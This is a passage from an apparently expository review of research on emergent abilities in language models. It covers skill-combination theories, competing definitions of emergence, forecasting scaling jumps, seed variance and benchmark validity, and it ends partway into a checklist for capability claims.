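*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), from a team that included Arora and Goyal, then tested how well models combine skills. The test uses a list of 101 language skills, all described on Wikipedia, and a list of 100 fairly rare topics. The skills include metaphor, red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and modus ponens (concluding Q from P and "if P then Q"). For each question, the tester draws k skills and one topic at random and asks the model for a short text about the topic that shows all the skills. The text can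 have at most k − 1 sentences, so a model that has to show three skills in a text about sewing gets only two sentences and can't give each skill its own.

GPT-4 graded the texts, giving one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. It graded every text three times, and the majority decided each point. Each model wrote three texts per combination, and only the best score counted. The table shows how often models got full marks, mostly across 100 combinations for each k.

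| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2 13B | 22% | 5% | 2% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2 7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

These models are now three years old, so the scores matter mainly as a test of the theory. The three Llama 2 models shared a training set, and the larger ones could generally handle more skills. Yu and colleagues place the drop-off in scores at two skills for the smallest model and three for the other two. This fits the direction the theory predicts but doesn't test the doubling rule, because the number of parameters increased tenfold while the training data stayed the same.

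GPT-4's scores fit the product rule fairly well. Its average share of the requested skills fell only from 96% with two skills to 84% with six. If it showed each skill independently, it would show all six 35% of the time (0.84⁶), and it did so 29% of the time. For four skills, the same calculation gives 60%, and the actual figure was 55%. The comparison is rough because this average gives a text no credit for its skills if it missed any of the other three points. The all-or-nothing rule is also mainly a scoring choice, since a text that shows five of six skills still combines five.

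Yu and colleagues also wanted to know whether GPT-4 was combining skills in new ways or repeating combinations from its training text. They estimated how many texts in the training corpus would contain a particular set of k skills and a particular topic:

expected texts = pₛᵏ × pₜ × L

Here pₛ is the average frequency of a skill, pₜ is the average frequency of a topic, and L is the number of sentences in the training corpus. For this calculation, they removed 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned its name. They estimated that pₛ was at most 0.0144, pₜ at most 0.0022 and L at most 5 × 10¹⁰. The corpus would then contain at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the five-skill combinations and 8% of the six-skill ones. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, at least 5 of the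 12 percentage points for five skills, and nearly all of its successes with six, must have come from new combinations.

The argument for five skills has little room for error. It assumes that skills occur independently in text, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. If sets of five skills occur together twice as often as independence implies, the corpus could contain 14% of the combinations, and GPT-4's 12% success rate would no longer be evidence that it produces new ones. With six skills, the argument would hold even if the estimate were too low by a factor of nearly 80, but it depends on few successes. Only about a third of random six-skill combinations avoid all 17 common skills, so if the team filtered its original 100 combinations, the 8% success rate amounts to two or three texts.

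The corpus was also a public substitute, RedPajama, because OpenAI had not released GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 graded its own work, and Yu and colleagues found that models tend to favour their own family when grading, although this bias was smaller for GPT models than for Llama. Human graders might not have solved the problem, since five researchers who tried grading disagreed with each other more than their average differed from GPT-4's grade.

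A more controlled test is to teach skills separately and see whether a model can combine them. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) added new words to a model's vocabulary and trained each word to improve one skill, leaving the model's other parameters unchanged. They report that models could combine these skills without training on the combination, both in tasks that transform strings of digits and on Skill-Mix. In the digit tasks, the researchers chose which combinations appeared in their training examples, so they didn't have to estimate this from word frequencies.

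### Skills as discrete units

In the product rule, a single skill can improve gradually. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose instead that models learn indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a model either has it or doesn't. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and larger models learn more of them. If the kth quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), then after a model has learned n quanta,

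loss above the minimum ∝ n^−α

The loss falls smoothly because it averages over many small jumps. This could explain how loss can be predictable while particular capabilities appear suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks. Each subtask asks whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 is odd or even, and other bits indicate which subtask to do. With α = 0.4, the tenth subtask appears about 25 times less often than the first. As they increased the training data or network size, the loss on each subtask stayed high and then dropped suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

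The results for language models were less clear-cut. The team measured the loss of Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling tokens monogenic if they depend on a single quantum and polygenic if they depend on several.

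A task that depends on many quanta should then improve gradually, unless the model learns them at about the same time. This is compatible with the product rule, under which needing more skills makes the rise steeper. Loss is a logarithm, so adding reductions in loss means multiplying probabilities. If a prediction starts with a loss of 5 and five quanta each remove 1 unit, the probability of the correct token goes from 0.7% to 1.8%, 5%, 14%, 37% and finally 100%. The last quantum accounts for most of the rise in accuracy, even though it removes the same amount of loss as each of the others.

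To look for quanta in a real model, the team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well. For each token, they computed how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, then grouped tokens with similar results. In one group, the tokens differed but each continued a sequence of numbers. Under the theory, group sizes should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The team measured an exponent of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but would also be compatible with many others.

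Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden jumps. Some of the sudden drops in loss on single tokens could also be noise, because they had only one model of each size. Later work gives some support to the idea that learning is discrete. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues found that groups of examples showed breakthroughs that the average loss had hidden.

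The order in which skills are learned is more doubtful. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that learning time is inversely proportional to a skill's frequency only under the simplest training method, in which larger gradients lead directly to faster learning. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for treating skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues had already suggested that a hierarchy of dependent skills might be more realistic. If long multiplication requires addition, for example, a model may learn multiplication late even when it is common in the training text.

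### Percolation in an invented language

Dependence between skills is central to an account that borrows from the physics of phase transitions, such as freezing. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, call a capability emergent if three things happen as data, computation or parameters increase:

- Performance improves discontinuously on a task that requires the capability.
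- Several tasks show such an improvement at the same time.
- The improvement coincides with the model learning a regularity in the data that these tasks share.

The last two conditions rule out many jumps that come only from a strict metric on one task. Grammar would be a good example of the shared regularity, because learning it helps with every task that involves writing sentences.

The researchers trained a small transformer on an invented language. Its grammar fixes the order of the parts of speech, and other rules determine which words can go together, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes, and the training sentences contain only 15% of the allowed pairs. The model had to write sentences freely, put scrambled words in order, and write sentences containing given words.

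The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its success at matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects went from almost zero to perfect. Scores on the two narrower tasks rose suddenly soon afterwards. An all-or-nothing metric can't explain this, because scores that gave partial credit also rose suddenly and the loss dropped too.

The model then began to match descriptive properties with entities it had not seen them with. It reached about 30% to 35%, when memorising the training pairs would have given at most 20%. To explain this, Lubana and colleagues draw a dot for every entity and property and a line for every pair that the model has seen together. If "man" and "lawyer" both appear with "stoic", and "man" also appears with "tall", the model could infer that a lawyer can be tall. With few lines, the dots form many small clusters and such inferences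 don't reach far. Once the number of lines passes a threshold, a large part of the graph joins into one cluster. Physicists call this percolation. For randomly placed lines, the threshold is approximately

number of pairs seen ≈ √(entities × properties)

Quadrupling the number of properties should therefore double the training time needed to reach the transition. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the transition in matching properties to entities moved as predicted. This is better evidence than fitting a curve to one jump, because the theory predicted how a change in the data would move the transition. But the experiment tested only how the transition moves, not exactly where it occurs. The prediction failed for putting scrambled words in order, where quadrupling the properties multiplied the training time needed by about eight. The researchers don't explain why.

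Percolation explains a later, less dramatic transition, in which success at matching properties didn't leap but began to climb faster, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The leap from almost zero to perfect came earlier, when the model learned to match verbs, and its timing didn't depend on the number of properties. The percolation result therefore fits poorly with the definition's requirement of "discontinuous" improvement. The 2024 version of the paper required only "nonlinear" improvement, which fits better but would also include the smooth curves of the product rule.

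### Skills chosen to fit the curve

The main objection to all these theories is that researchers rarely know in advance which skills a task requires. Given a steep curve, they can nearly always find a set of skills that would produce it. If success on a task rises from 3% to 59%, for example, the product rule is consistent with any of these explanations:

| Number of independent skills | Success on each skill before | Success on each skill after |
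|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 59% |
| 2 | 18% | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 71% | 95% |

If we assume the task combines ten skills, each skill seems to improve only modestly, but if we assume it uses one, that skill jumps as sharply as the task score. We can't determine which row is right from the curve for the whole task. We also can't safely take the list of skills from a textbook or a taxonomy of human cognition, because the model may solve the task differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, so a researcher who broke addition into columns and carrying would have measured skills that the model wasn't using.

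Arora and Goyal's theorem works for any list of skills, so nobody has to know the real one. But anyone who wants to test the theory still has to choose some skills, as Yu and colleagues did, and a different list might give different results. Removing 17 common skills and marking more strictly cut GPT-4's score on six-skill combinations from 29% to 8%.

Another reply is to use artificial tasks, where researchers know what the skills are because they built them in. The coloured shapes, the sums of bits and the invented language are all tasks of this kind. They show that combining skills can produce a steep rise, but not that it produced the rise in GPT-3's arithmetic. Okawa and colleagues say only that the product rule may partly explain emergence in large models, and they warn against applying their results directly to such models.

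Researchers can also try to find the skills in real data. Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by their effect on the parameters. This avoids human categories but assumes that each token depends on one quantum, which they say is probably unrealistic. Berthon and colleagues recommend using experts or a strong language model to label the skills each example requires. These labels are easier to understand but may not match what the model being studied does internally.

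The most convincing reply would be a successful prediction. A team could fix the list of skills, measure each one separately in smaller models, and predict the score on the combined task before testing a larger model. If the score were well below the predicted product, the larger model might have the skills but be unable to combine them, or the list might be missing a skill. Lubana and colleagues similarly suggest finding what tasks that jump together have in common, building a test for it, and using that test to predict when a new training run will jump. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* also cites 2026 work by Liu and colleagues, who found that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. The product rule predicts this order, but so does any theory in which the combined task depends on its parts.

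## What else "emergent" can mean, and how each meaning is tested

People use "emergent" for several different claims. The 2022 definition combines two of them, that smaller models lack the ability and that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from their scores. The argument about metrics is mostly about another claim, that the rise in scores is sharp. If a team predicts a jump in scores before training the model, the jump could still be sharp, and something new could still have formed inside the model. Physicists and complexity scientists have stricter meanings of their own.

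One case can be emergent in some of these senses but not in others. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

| What "emergent" means | Evidence that would establish it | GPT-3's addition |
|---|---|---|
| Absent, then present | Small models do no better than guessing, even on a very large test | Probably not, since 1% is above guessing |
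| Sharp | A steep rise that survives partial credit, many model sizes and repeated training runs | Steep with exact match, gradual with partial credit, untested with repeated runs |
| Unpredictable | Serious forecasts from smaller models that fail | Not shown |
| A phase transition | A change that becomes narrower as models grow | Not tested |
| A new level of description | A few internal quantities that predict the behaviour | Unknown |

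### Absent, present and sharp

The most common sum of two three-digit numbers is 1,099, and a model that always gave this answer would be right about once in 900 attempts. The 6-billion-parameter model got 1% right, about nine times the rate of this best blind guess, so it already had a trace of the capability unless its score was luck on a small test. Someone who requires a 50% success rate can still say that the capability was absent at 13 billion parameters and present at 175 billion, but they must state that threshold.

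When a small model fails a task, it can also be unclear which capability it lacks. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites Lu and colleagues' argument that so-called emergent abilities come from a predictable improvement in using the examples in a prompt, together with training to follow instructions. A small model might be able to add but fail to work out from two solved sums that it should add the next pair. A jump in scores for larger models would then come from better reading of the prompt. To check for this, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) recommends comparing scores with solved examples, with instructions only and with neither.

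Zhao also describes how mixing easy and hard questions can produce a sharp rise without an all-or-nothing metric. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of each. Over three model sizes, accuracy on the hard questions rises from 0% to 20% to 50%, while accuracy on the easy ones falls from 40% to 20% and then rises to 70%. The combined score is 20%, 20% and 60%, so it stays flat and then jumps, even though accuracy on the hard questions improved steadily. The GPT-3 result in the 2022 paper came from a mixed arithmetic test of this general kind.

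### The complexity-science critique

Complexity scientists study systems with many interacting parts, such as fluids, flocks and economies. Krakauer and colleagues call a property of such a system emergent only if it allows a new and shorter description of the whole. A physicist could track the position and momentum of every molecule in a fluid, but fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. Replacing many details with a few summary quantities is called coarse-graining. It succeeds when those quantities are enough to predict what the system will do.

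Under this definition, an abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. For example, a computer program may fail every test until a programmer adds the last missing loop, and then pass them all. Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergence, because the program had only been unfinished.

They also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts following simple rules produce complicated behaviour. Quartz, for example, gets its electrical properties from the way its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, not from design or selection. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system has absorbed a great deal of structure from its surroundings, as brains and economies do. Language models belong to this kind, since training adjusts every parameter to fit a huge amount of text.

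A knowledge-in system may have an impressive ability only because training put it there, so Krakauer and colleagues want evidence about the parts as well as the whole. Flocking counts as emergent because scientists can state both the local rules (each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays close) and the collective behaviour that results. A test score measures only the whole model's behaviour, so even a steep rise in scores can't establish emergence in this sense.

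They list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should hold:

- Adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly from one organisation to another, as in a phase transition.
- The system uses compressed internal representations.
- It develops a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities.
- What it learns on one task helps with different tasks.

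One of the best candidates Krakauer and colleagues discuss is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, which looks like a compact internal model of the game. But a later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence weak that the network relies on it to predict moves.

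The case for emergence is stronger for the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add with remainders. Five frequencies and school trigonometry predict its output without reference to individual parameters, and the method works on sums not in the training data. The case is weaker for Llama 3 8B, because Nikankin and colleagues could explain its arithmetic only with a large collection of neurons that follow separate rules of thumb. The question is open for GPT-3 because OpenAI has not released its parameters, so outside researchers can't look for a compact mechanism.

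The critique is right that a curve of scores against scale can't show what happened inside a model. But its definition is harder to apply than it sounds, because it sets no limit on how long the new description can be. Five frequencies clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether 20 rules of thumb would, or 200. The complaint that training "programs" the behaviour is only partly convincing, since GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text and did not specify addition. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that language may act as a kind of programming language, but accept that there is no definitive evidence for this.

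This meaning of emergence is seldom the most important one for safety. A model that suddenly starts writing working exploits is equally dangerous whether it relies on an elegant internal theory or on thousands of rules of thumb. Knowing which it relies on would mainly help predict how far the capability extends.

### What a phase transition would look like

Krakauer and colleagues object to the common comparison between jumps in test scores and water boiling. They argue that temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" summarises billions of interdependent parameters and a vast amount of text. They add that nobody has shown that language models have distinct phases, or that a jump in accuracy coincides with a reorganisation of the whole network.

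Zhao turns the comparison into something testable. His book is a synthesis of other people's results, mostly without claims of new discoveries, and it does not appear to have been peer-reviewed. It defines emergence for a sequence of models together with a chosen measurement, or observable:

A_s(λ) = average of m(M_s, x, y) over questions drawn under condition λ

M_s is the model at size s, x is a question, y is its correct answer and m is the metric. λ is a condition the researcher varies separately from size, such as the number of digits in a sum or the variety of tasks in training. An observable is a candidate for emergence if its curve against λ is smooth for every finite model but, as s grows, approaches a curve that changes sharply at a critical value, λ_c. There could therefore still be a phase transition even if the curve is gradual in every model trained so far.

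What would count as evidence is the way the curve narrows. Physicists use a formula called finite-size scaling, which in its simplest form is

A_s(λ) ≈ F((λ − λ_c) × s^(1/ν))

F is one fixed curve, and ν is a constant that sets how quickly the transition narrows. Suppose λ is the share of the training text that consists of sums, and accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as that share goes from 1% to 3%. The transition is then two percentage points wide. If ν is 1, it should be only 0.2 points wide when s is ten times as large, and if ν is 2, about 0.6 points. If the width stays at two points however large the models get, the curve is steep but there is no phase transition. (In a later passage the book gives the width as s^(−ν), which disagrees with the formula unless ν is 1.)

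This test can't be applied to GPT-3's results, because the published curve varies only the size of the model. That is like graphing how water behaves at one temperature in larger and larger pots. Even a study that varied the number of digits might find no fixed critical value. If larger models just handle longer sums, the drop in accuracy would move to longer sums as models grow, instead of becoming sharper at one length.

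Simplified systems give clearer results. Zhao describes a theory of transformers that use a simpler, linear form of attention and have to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. The theory predicts two regimes as the dimension of the problem, the length of the prompt and the number of training tasks grow in fixed proportion. The model memorises the training tasks if they have little variety, and learns to infer new ones if they have enough. Lubana and colleagues also tested how a transition moves in their percolation experiment, but not whether it narrows as models grow.

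Even a confirmed phase transition would not show which mechanism is responsible. Zhao therefore separately defines "mechanistic emergence", which requires an internal quantity that predicts the score and becomes qualitatively different from what small models use. To test for it, researchers would check that disabling a circuit removes the capability and that putting the circuit's output back restores it.

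### Emergence as the existence of a limit

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that shows no sign of peer review, defines emergence more broadly. A model displays emergence if its performance, E(N, P, K), approaches a definite value as the amount of training data (N), the number of parameters (P) and the number of training steps (K) all grow without limit. A scaling law is then the rate at which real models approach that value.

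Most of the theory is about whether a network has a stable limit as its depth goes to infinity. It treats each block of layers as an operation and measures how much repeating that operation stretches the differences between inputs. If later blocks kept stretching these differences, even slightly, the output would blow up as the network got deeper. The paper claims to prove that a stable limit exists only if the stretching factor is at most 1 for all blocks beyond some depth and the blocks settle quickly enough towards a single operation. It concludes that networks built like GPT-2 meet these conditions but those built like GPT-1 don't.

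Researchers can test parts of the theory by estimating the stretching factor in existing networks and checking the predicted rates of improvement, which are exponential in training steps and follow power laws in data and model size. The theory assumes that training eventually finds the best parameters, that models grow in depth while their width stays finite, and that the order in which the three quantities go to infinity doesn't matter.

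This definition of emergence is far too easy to satisfy. If a family of models scored zero on addition at every size, its score would approach a definite value, zero, so the family would count as emergent. To justify exchanging the limits, the paper also assumes that excess loss never rises as data, parameters and training steps increase. Excess loss can't fall below zero, and a quantity that never rises and has a lower bound always approaches a limit, so under this assumption every model family displays emergence. GPT-3's architecture is nearly the same as GPT-2's, so GPT-3 would presumably count as emergent under the theory too, but the rise from 8% to 80% would play no part in that classification.

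### Emergence as crossing a threshold

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026), a preprint that names no journal or conference, defines emergence relative to an observer's threshold. Let s_λ be the confidence that a model gives to a statement, where λ now means the model's scale itself. The statement is emergent at a threshold τ if s_λ approaches 1 as scale grows, is below τ at some scale, and stays above τ from some larger scale onwards.

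If the shortfall from full confidence, 1 − s_λ, is never more than a × λ^(−α), then confidence must have reached the threshold by

λ = (a / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

With a = 1, α = 1 and τ = 0.9, that scale is 10. If the shortfall is exactly 1/λ, confidence rises only from 0.889 to 0.9 between λ = 9 and λ = 10, but the result of a test with a pass mark of 0.9 changes from "fail" to "pass". If an answer has k parts that must all be correct, the scale at which crossing the threshold is guaranteed is multiplied by k^(1/α). With four parts and α = 0.5, it is 16 times as large.

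The formula gives the latest scale at which the capability should become visible, but the capability may appear much earlier. Under the proposal, testers would check the threshold explanation by rescoring the same outputs with a continuous measure. If that measure also jumps, the threshold did not create the jump.

The definition requires confidence to go all the way to 1. A model family whose accuracy on long sums levelled off at 95% would cross a threshold of 90% and stay above it, yet would not count as emergent. GPT-3's three-digit addition probably does count, if accuracy would have kept rising towards 100% in larger models. Almost any capability that improves steadily towards perfection would also count, so the definition is useful for explaining how jumps can appear but is a weak test of whether anything unusual happened.

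Alpay and Alakkad also ran a small experiment with nine models from five developers. Six of its 23 questions asked for two numbers: the scale at which a given curve crosses a threshold and the size of the last step. Eight models got none of the six completely right, while Qwen3 14B got all of them. Alpay and Alakkad attribute this jump to the scoring, saying that partial credit rose gradually. But in their results, none of the eight earned more than 1 of 6 points with partial credit, while Qwen3 14B earned all 6. The jump therefore remains on the continuous measure, which they say would count against their explanation. The results also don't form a scaling curve, because the models come from different families and Qwen3 14B is smaller than Gemma 3 27B, which got none of the six completely right.

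### Forecasts and curves drawn afterwards

Unpredictability is the meaning with the clearest practical consequences, and the obvious way to test it is to try to predict. Studies often use the word "predict" for three quite different achievements:

- A researcher finds a measure that rises smoothly across models whose scores are already known.
- A researcher fits a curve to small models and checks it against larger models whose scores were left out of the fit.
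- A researcher publishes a forecast before anyone has trained or tested the larger model.

A smooth curve found after the results are known is the weakest evidence, because researchers can keep trying measures until one looks smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues found such a curve by rescoring GPT-3, but nobody had used their measure to predict the largest model's score in advance. Fitting the curve to smaller models and checking it against larger ones is a much better test, although researchers who already know roughly how the larger models scored may still choose a method that suits those results.

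The figures for three-digit addition show that a forecast can depend heavily on the choice of method. Suppose a forecaster knew only that accuracy was 1% with 6 billion parameters and 8% with 13 billion. Three simple rules would have given these predictions for 175 billion.

| Rule for extending the trend | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises by the same number of points with each doubling in size | 32% |
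| The error rate on single digits falls as a power law | 52% |
| The negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power law | 72% |

The actual figure was 80%. The last rule, which follows from the mathematical model in which loss is a power law and mistakes are independent, comes fairly close. So extrapolation could have roughly predicted the jump. But this calculation was made after the result was known, and all three rules fit the two data points perfectly. A forecaster in 2020 would have had little reason to prefer 72% to 32%.

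The prediction is also sensitive to the lowest score. An accuracy reported as 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding, and the last rule's prediction falls from 81% to 63% across that range. More attempts would narrow the range. If a tester keeps sampling until a model has given 100 correct answers, which takes about 10,000 attempts at a success rate of 1%, the estimate will typically be off by at most a tenth of the true rate. The prediction then varies only between about 70% and 73%, if the 8% is exact. With enough sampling, a test can detect any success rate above zero. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* presents an approach based on measuring very low success rates.

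Multiple-choice tests need a different solution. Schaeffer's later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), contrasts the well-established laws for training loss with the much less conclusive evidence on particular capabilities. For multiple choice, part of the difficulty is that the correct and wrong options can become more probable together, as they did in LaMDA. A smooth trend for the correct option is therefore not enough to predict when the model's choice will change, and a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too.

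### Fine-tuning small models to see further ahead

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict whether the next generation of models would score above chance on a task when every available model scores at chance. Their method relies on the finding that fine-tuning models on a task makes scores start to rise in less capable models than they otherwise would.

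An invented example shows how this can produce a forecast. Models trained on 10,000 examples begin to beat chance at 1 billion parameters, those trained on 1,000 examples at 2 billion, and those trained on 100 examples at 4 billion. Each tenfold cut in examples doubles the size needed. If the pattern continues, a model given only ten examples should begin to beat chance at about 8 billion parameters, a size nobody in this example has trained yet. Snell and colleagues fit a curve of this kind, which they call an emergence law.

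They tested it on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). Using only small models, they could in some cases accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have begun to improve. Larger open models had already shown the jump on all four benchmarks, so they were checking their forecasts against known results.

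This is real but modest evidence against the strong claim that scores at chance contain no warning. The method succeeded "in some cases" on four benchmarks, which leaves open how a developer would know beforehand whether it would work on a new task. A factor of four is also small compared with the step from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, which is a factor of 13 and increases computation by about as much if both models train on the same amount of text. The method also needs suitable training examples, so using it to forecast a dangerous capability would mean training small models to have that capability.

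### One size, two outcomes

A forecast for a model family may still be wrong about the next model. Every training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the initial parameters and often the order of the data. Berti and colleagues describe experiments with hundreds of small transformers in which runs of the same size split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), from the same line of work, shows how this affects scaling curves. The researchers tested whether models could handle longer inputs than those they had trained on. They plotted scores against scale for each seed, then measured how closely each curve resembled a breakthrough and how closely it resembled a straight line. For the same task, they could easily find seeds that produced breakthrough curves and seeds that produced nearly straight ones. A curve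 can even fall after rising if a larger model happens to land in the failing group.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar variation in Pythia language models. In one task, the prompt counts from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model must continue with 9. At the smaller sizes, the model learned this in some runs and never did in others. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. The capability also appeared at different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models.

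The success condition is narrow, since a model passes if its most probable next token is right for one prompt. The researchers report that their findings also hold with several prompts. But ten runs are too few to show that a model of 160 million parameters always learns the task. If the true success rate were 74%, all ten would still succeed about one time in twenty.

Random seeds therefore limit how precise a forecast made before training can be. Even if a developer correctly predicts that 70% of runs at a given size would produce a capability, the best possible forecast for the model it releases is a 70% chance. A developer that trains only one very large model also can't tell from the result whether the 70% figure was right.

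Forecasts made during training could do better, because they can use signs from the run itself. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a preprint from September, cites earlier work on predicting grokking and the formation of induction heads. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, which would be enough to continue the counting prompt. The preprint claims to forecast emergence for each seed, with calibrated intervals, a certified false-alarm rate and a preregistered blind test.

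Each of those features addresses a weakness in the earlier record. Calibrated 90% intervals should contain the actual time of emergence in about nine runs out of ten. A false-alarm rate matters because a method that always predicts a jump will never miss one. Registering the test beforehand stops researchers from choosing the measure or the pass mark after they see the results. The claim is weeks old, so other groups have had little time to check it. Even if it holds up, a warning during training can help a developer decide whether to continue the run, but it comes too late to help them decide how large a model to train.

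## Stating a capability claim so that evidence could refute it

A forecaster who predicts that the next model will be able to add must say beforehand what would count as adding, or no result can refute the prediction. Claims about existing models have the same problem, because people can explain away almost any success or failure after the test.

### From a score to a conclusion

Educational testers have long had to justify what they conclude from exam results, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt their method to machine learning. They summarise it in a formula:

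M(F) ∧ A → I

The scores of a set of models support a conclusion only together with certain assumptions. The tester first states the conclusion, then lists assumptions under which it would follow from the scores, looks for evidence for and against each assumption, and narrows the conclusion to fit that evidence.

Suppose a model gets 930 out of 1,000 randomly chosen sums right. More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions.

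| Conclusion | Assumptions it adds |
|---|---|
| The model would get about 93% of other sums of this kind right | It did not train on the test sums; the sums are independent draws; there are enough of them |
| It would do about as well with other wordings and layouts | Accuracy holds up when these change; other reasonable metrics agree |
| It can add | The sums cover what people mean by addition; the metric reflects success at it |
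| A shop should use it to total bills | The benefits outweigh the errors; the errors don't fall unfairly on some customers; there are no harmful wider effects |

Freiesleben and Zezulka call these steps generalisation, extrapolation, conceptualisation and decision. Generalisation uses ordinary statistics. If the 1,000 sums are independent draws, the model's true accuracy on such sums is probably within 1.6 percentage points of 93%. A million more sums would shrink that margin but provide no evidence about other wordings.

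Separating the steps also helps locate a disagreement. Two researchers might accept the same scores and still disagree about whether sums written in invented symbols belong in a test of addition. More scores won't settle that, because the disagreement is about conceptualisation.

One of Freiesleben and Zezulka's examples is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to measure progress in image recognition. The reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set using the original procedure, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. The metric was also lenient because it allowed five guesses per photograph. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would count as fully correct.

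Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that models which rank higher on ImageNet tend to rank higher on other sets of images, not that the ImageNet error rate is the error rate for image recognition in general. Evidence could easily refute this narrower claim, for example if a new set of photographs reversed the ranking.

Finding that a listed assumption is false removes support for the conclusion without refuting it, because the assumptions are sufficient for the conclusion but not always necessary. For abstract capabilities such as reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka also require a theory of what the capability is and how it relates to others. They accept that such a theory is much harder to provide than to ask for, and Freiesleben later proposed networks of related capabilities to fill the gap.

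### How far benchmarks fall short

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly every benchmark paper had a weakness in at least one area.

| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
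| Chose at least some test items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, meaning the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. The figure for statistical tests is the most surprising, because generalisation is the easiest of the four steps to check. On a test with 100 independent questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, so a four-point lead over another model could easily be luck.

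Test items chosen for convenience can bias a result, and adding more of them won't remove the bias. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it would do with larger numbers. Readily available data like this made up all of the data in 12.3% of benchmarks and part of it in another 27.0%.

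Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, the set of maths word problems on which Du and colleagues found a loss threshold. They consider it a generally valid test of how well models answer grade-school maths questions. The paper that introduced GSM8K also presents it as a way to probe informal reasoning, but a model can also fail a problem because it misreads the text or makes an arithmetic mistake. Bean and colleagues suggest measuring the demand for each skill separately, and letting models answer with an expression such as 3 × 12 + 5 that the scoring software evaluates. They note that models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the originals had leaked into training data.

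These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, so it may not describe the evaluations behind safety decisions.

### A checklist for "this model can add"

A capability claim should cover eight things, and the claimant should settle all of them before running the test. Here is one way to do it for addition.

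| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The model and where it ends | A named version with its usual tokenizer and no code tool |
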